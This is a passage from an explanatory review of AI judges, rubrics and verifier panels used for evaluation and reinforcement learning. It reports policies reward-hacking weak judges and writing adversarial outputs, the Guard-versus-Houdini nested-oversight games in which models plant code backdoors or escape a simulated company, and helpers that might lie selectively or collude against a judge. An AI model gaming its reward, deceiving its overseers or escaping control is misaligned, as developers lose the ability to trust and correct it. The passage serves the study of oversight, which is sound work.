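Size was a poor guide to which judge to trust. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, all used with the same policy, the final h was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Even the Qwen judge eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. One of these answers had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

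The kind of error also affects how soon a policy starts to exploit it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one known bias at a time, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. On an instruction-following task, hacking began around step 116 for the words, which were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones. It began around step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. Ordinary training had probably made the words more frequent before the policy began to exploit them. Once hacking began, it spread more slowly if the bias favoured a format that was hard for the policy to produce. No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings.

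Rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from known answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a trick that fools the judge on one problem often works on others, while mathematical skill may be more specific to the problem. A few exploitable problems could therefore affect a model's behaviour well beyond those problems.

### Do finer criteria prevent exploitation?

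With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions, which should make it harder to persuade. Shen and colleagues' finer criteria improved results on separate tests, though by far less than the 160% rise in reward. Whether finer criteria help depends on whether the policy is exploiting mistakes by the judge or gaps in the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two problems separately. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

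In 36% of the incorrect passes, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, so splitting such criteria should help. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. More precise wording might prevent some of these errors.

A better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without one. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less factually correct. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Dividing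 "explains the treatment" into ten facts would give the model ten things to mention without adding any penalty for false or useless statements.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to testing fineness directly, because it kept the medical criteria the same and changed how the judge scored them. In the table, coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

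| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then added | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria grouped, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training the model on separate scores for each criterion more than halved the appropriateness of its answers. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone was not the cause.

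The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Editing the original model's answers to name a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping removed the benefit of just naming items and recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving the list a single score recovered nearly 40%. Neither change brought appropriateness close to the original model's level, and both helped much less on science questions.

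Finer criteria make it harder for a policy to pass a criterion by meeting half of it, but they can also encourage the policy to collect easy points and neglect whatever the rubric does not cover.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step to make easy points less dependable. A stronger judge's score on science questions still fell from its peak, but by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. Splitting can weaken this remedy by creating criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which worked better. Other methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response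 to errors by the model being trained.

Most of these results depend on a stronger AI judge to decide whether answers improved, and a policy may learn to fool that judge too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. The same outputs did well on Arena-Hard, a common chatbot benchmark.

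Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked, even in the two runs where the weak judge's score gave no reason to stop. RecurSE needed 100 prompts with human-checked labels to choose a stopping point. But the new signal shows only when the policy has stopped learning the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric rewards worse answers.

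## How are the results combined, and do errors cancel or build up?

In the clinic example, the same five reports could give the paper a score of 80% or lead the judge to reject it, depending on the aggregation rule. The rule also determines which of the helpers' mistakes affect the verdict.

### What each rule does with a mistake

Suppose an artefact has 20 parts and a different helper checks each one. If each helper is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all 20 helpers will be right only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The table shows how this affects the overall result under three rules for combining their judgments.

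| Rule | Accepts a sound artefact | Accepts an artefact with one fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 parts must pass | 36% | 2% |
| At least 16 of the 20 must pass | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Three helpers vote on each part, and all 20 parts must pass | 86% | 0.6% |

If every part must pass, a single false alarm causes good work to be rejected. If only 16 of 20 parts must pass, false alarms rarely change the result, but work with a fatal flaw in one part can also pass because the other 19 outweigh it. A weighted sum with a pass mark has the same weakness unless somebody knew beforehand which part could be fatal and gave it enough weight.

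The third rule works best because it uses voting only where several helpers answer the same question. Voting reduces the error rate on each part from 5% to 0.7%, but only if the three helpers make their mistakes independently. It also takes 60 reports instead of 20.

A judge who reads the reports can notice details that a formula can't, such as the number 1,800 appearing in two reports with "pass" verdicts. But the judge is another source of error and may give a persuasive report too much weight.

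### One objection or a majority?

When several helpers check the same thing, a majority vote is not always the best way to combine their answers. Suppose each helper independently has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle error in a proof. The chance that at least one of five spots it is 83%, but the chance that three or more do is only 16%, so a majority vote would usually pass the proof.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared majority voting with a stricter rule that rejects a proof if any check finds an error. They tested both on competition proofs that experts had graded. Majority voting made almost no difference, however many times a model checked each proof, but the stricter rule worked better with every added check. In the most efficient version, the model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter,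 and stops when it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of faulty proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

Some of that measured loss came from errors in the experts' marking. The researchers examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the experts had marked correct. Nine contained a critical error that the experts had missed, nine contained a minor one, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless. Of 20 such objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless. Rejecting a proof on a single objection therefore suits helpers whose objections are usually right.

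Voting can also go wrong when helpers are split into groups and each group passes on only its majority verdict. Suppose nine helpers work in three groups of three. If two helpers in the first group and two in the second vote "pass" and everyone else votes "fail", the final verdict is "pass" with only four of the nine votes. According to *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), the final verdict differs from the majority of all nine votes in 54 of the 512 possible combinations. With three levels and 27 helpers, eight "pass" votes could be enough for a "pass" verdict. Groups can avoid this problem by passing on their vote counts instead.

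### What a sum rewards

The formula for combining verdicts seems to matter little when comparing finished answers. Qian and colleagues kept the verdicts on a rubric's leaves fixed and compared a plain weighted average with averaging level by level up the tree. Averaging up the tree lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.6% with one judge and from 73.0% to 71.3% with another.

The formula for combining scores matters much more in training, because a weighted sum encourages the policy to collect points from easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calculates how grouping criteria changes this incentive. If a group counts only when all its criteria are met, meeting one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the rest are met too. In a group of three where the other two each have an independent 50% chance of being met, meeting the third adds an average of a quarter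 of the group's reward. But a policy that always fails one criterion in a group learns nothing from improving on the others.

The study's full method also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's reward, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the appropriateness of medical answers from 26.0 under the sum to 36.8 and slightly improved coverage, but appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's score. The method adds up the groups' rewards, so a policy can still make up for failing one group by passing another.

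*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can still affect the total score unequally. Suppose a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10. Meeting the first criterion raises its score from 1 to 9, while meeting the second raises its score only from 5 to 6. The judge ranks answers correctly on both criteria, but the first has eight times the effect on the total.

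### When do errors cancel?

Suppose K judges answer the same question. Each has an error rate of e, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. On average, a share e of the panel is wrong, however large the panel is. Adding judges changes only how much that share varies from one item to the next. Its variance is

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If each judge's error rate e is below one half, a small variance in the share of judges who are wrong means they will rarely form a majority. With an error rate of 20%, the variance is 0.16 for a single judge. For five judges with independent errors, it falls to 0.032, and the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.8, the variance is 0.134, only slightly lower than for one judge, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.128.

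The correlation alone does not determine how often the majority is wrong. But if the five judges gave one shared verdict 80% of the time and decided independently the rest of the time, the majority would be wrong in about 17% of cases.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels of small models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models judged whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct, and were given the right answers to compare against. The ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. The best panel's lead of 0.06 points is well within chance, especially since it was the highest of ten scores, and the panel needed three times as many model calls.

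Three of the five judges belonged to the Phi-4 family and two to Qwen3, so a more varied panel might have done better. Tests with more families suggest the improvement would be small.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For K judges with an average error correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would have the same variance is K / (1 + (K − 1)r), which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

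The panel of nine models scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have scored about 94%, and all nine models would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items instead of 51. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Changing how the verdicts were combined didn't reliably help either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Weights based on correlations, an idea that Shen and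 colleagues applied to rubric criteria, recovered 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But that does not fully explain the result, because on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

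Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two independent votes on similar tasks. They also found that replacing one or two of the strongest judges in panels of five or seven with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding the right replacements required the correct answers, which a developer may not have.

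Even models that work differently can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They examined the verdicts where Jev was most confident but disagreed with human ratings. The ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of these errors, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of the errors could come from the human labels, because the raters disagreed with each other on most of these items and may have followed conventions that the rubrics did not state.

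### Helpers copied from one model

Developers often use copies of one model as helpers because this is simple and cheap. Combining the copies' answers to the same question removes some random variation, but not the errors the model makes consistently.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared three ways of using one nine-billion-parameter model to check 300 claims against the same evidence:

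- **One judge.** The model reads the evidence and gives a verdict.
- **A vote of five.** The same model answers five times, with the evidence in a different order each time.
- **A tribunal.** One copy quotes evidence about the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program confirms that the quotations are genuine. A third copy, the auditor, assesses what each quotation shows without seeing what the others said it showed. A fixed rule then gives a verdict or abstains.

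| Method | Correct, out of 300 | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 1.1 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 5.5 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 3.7 |

The tribunal's verdicts were about as reliable as the single judge's (78% and 75% correct), but it abstained on 132 claims. It also almost never returned "conflicting evidence", the correct verdict for 45 claims. When the researchers used the single judge's verdict wherever the tribunal abstained, the combination got 195 claims right, about the same as the vote.

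Dividing the work into separate roles did not make the tribunal's errors independent of the single judge's. In an earlier test with the same model in every role, all 22 of the tribunal's wrong verdicts were on claims that the single judge also got wrong. In the main experiment, the researchers tried a larger auditor and one from another model family, but neither made the tribunal's verdicts more reliable or more independent of the judge's.

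The same problem can arise between the judge and the policy. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research which found that judges give a model higher scores when its mistakes resemble their own. If developers use copies of the policy as helpers, training may favour the errors that the helpers cannot detect.

Correlated errors can help when all 20 parts must pass, because shared false alarms reject fewer sound artefacts than independent ones do. If errors were perfectly correlated, the first rule in the opening table would accept 95% of sound artefacts instead of 36%, but extra copies would not improve the chance of catching a flaw.

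### Would specialists make different errors?

Specialist evaluators might help, since a model trained to check statistics might notice things a general judge misses. Kohli considers it an open question whether specialist training would make judges' errors independent enough.

In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a single reward model with a team of specialists, whose roles included assessing the reasoning, penalising repetition and monitoring training for instability. They combined the specialists' scores with exact checks of the answer and its format, and used the result to train a model with half a billion parameters.

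| Reward | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Reasoning score (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.6% | 0.659 |
| Two specialists | 22.2% | 0.423 |
| Three specialists | 22.9% | 0.398 |
| Four specialists | 29.9% | 0.610 |

The mathematics results improved, but the reasoning score was lower with every team. The largest gain in mathematics came from adding the fourth specialist, which created extra training data, so the gain may not have come from better judgment. The researchers did not measure whether the specialists made different errors. Their reward could encourage shared errors, because it gave credit when the specialists agreed.

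A new job title gives a helper no new information. Giving helpers different evidence seems more promising, as when one helper in the clinic example ran the code.

### Overseeing a chain of stronger systems

In nested oversight, each system that passes is trusted to oversee a stronger one, so this is another case where all parts must pass.

Engels and colleagues studied it with four games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini. They rated how well models played each role on the Elo scale, where the Guard's chance of winning is

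1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

G is the Guard's rating in the game and H is Houdini's. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

Smaller steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. In the following hypothetical example, the final system's general ability is 400 points higher than the first Guard's. A Guard would beat an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time, and ratings in both roles rise one point for each point of general ability.

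| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here, but if the game favoured neither side, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Intermediate systems therefore help only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight.

These are the estimated chances for the four real games when the final system is 400 points more capable, using the best number of steps for each:

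| Game | The Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

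In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guard more than Houdini, so the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdini more. Two steps were best for a limited range of gaps, and beyond that a single step was best. More capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at disguising a working one.

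The estimates come from models that the researchers told to deceive, and this deception may differ from deception that a model learned in training. The estimates also treat the steps as independent, but in a real chain, a Houdini that fooled one Guard would become the next Guard and could let every later system through.

### Dishonest and colluding helpers

Dishonest helpers are a problem for every rule. A helper that is right 95% of the time might be wrong on a random 5% of questions, or it might lie only on the questions that matter. The figures in the opening table and the variance formula hold only if past error rates predict future ones, so they are unreliable when a helper lies selectively.

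The rules for combining results differ in what one dishonest helper can achieve. If all parts must pass, the helper can block any artefact, but it can hide a flaw only in the part it checks. Under a majority vote, it has little effect unless the vote is close. If a judge reads the reports and decides, the judge could expose the helper or be persuaded by it.

When the helpers are copies of one model, there may be no single copy that disagrees with the rest. If one copy has a reason to deceive, the others probably do too, and they might coordinate without exchanging messages. Debate depends on the two models having opposing aims, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

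No method of combining reports can recover information that every helper withholds, so developers need evidence from outside the helpers. They can plant known flaws to see whether helpers report them, have people recheck randomly chosen reports, and require helpers to give evidence that a program can check.

### What does each method cost?

Suppose an artefact has 1,000 parts. In a full tree, one helper checks each part, and others combine the reports in groups of ten. The table compares the number of model calls. For sampling, this is the number needed for a 95% chance of checking at least one faulty part.

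| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One strong judge | 1 |
| Whole, then halves, then quarters | Up to 7 |
| Random sample, if 5% of parts are faulty | About 60 |
| Random sample, if one part is faulty | 950 |
| Full tree | 1,111 |

Sampling saves a lot of checking only when faults are common, so the debate protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues rejects arguments that a few errors could overturn.

The number of calls can be misleading, because a call that reads one page takes less compute than one that reads a whole book. If each helper in the tree reads only its own part, the bottom level reads about as much text as one strong judge. If each helper reads the whole artefact to avoid missing context, the bottom level reads 1,000 times as much. Repeating the checks adds more reading in either case. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's systems checked each candidate proof 64 times, so one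 olympiad problem could take thousands of calls.

A larger model can be a weaker judge. In the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the smaller model got 186 claims right, while one three times its size got 156, mainly because the larger model more often answered that there was not enough information.

A cascade uses a cheaper judge for the cases that judge is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated that, with Jev as the first judge, a cascade could match the best ordinary judge for less than half the cost on seven of nine sets of material. The cascade improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because both judges tended to make the same confident errors.

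Rechecking only the cases where helpers disagree is risky, because in Kohli's test about a tenth of the panel's errors came with a unanimous verdict. Near ties are worth a second check, but some rechecks should go to unanimous cases chosen at random. Before using a panel, developers can measure how much its members' errors overlap. Kohli's estimates of this overlap settled after about 200 items with known answers.
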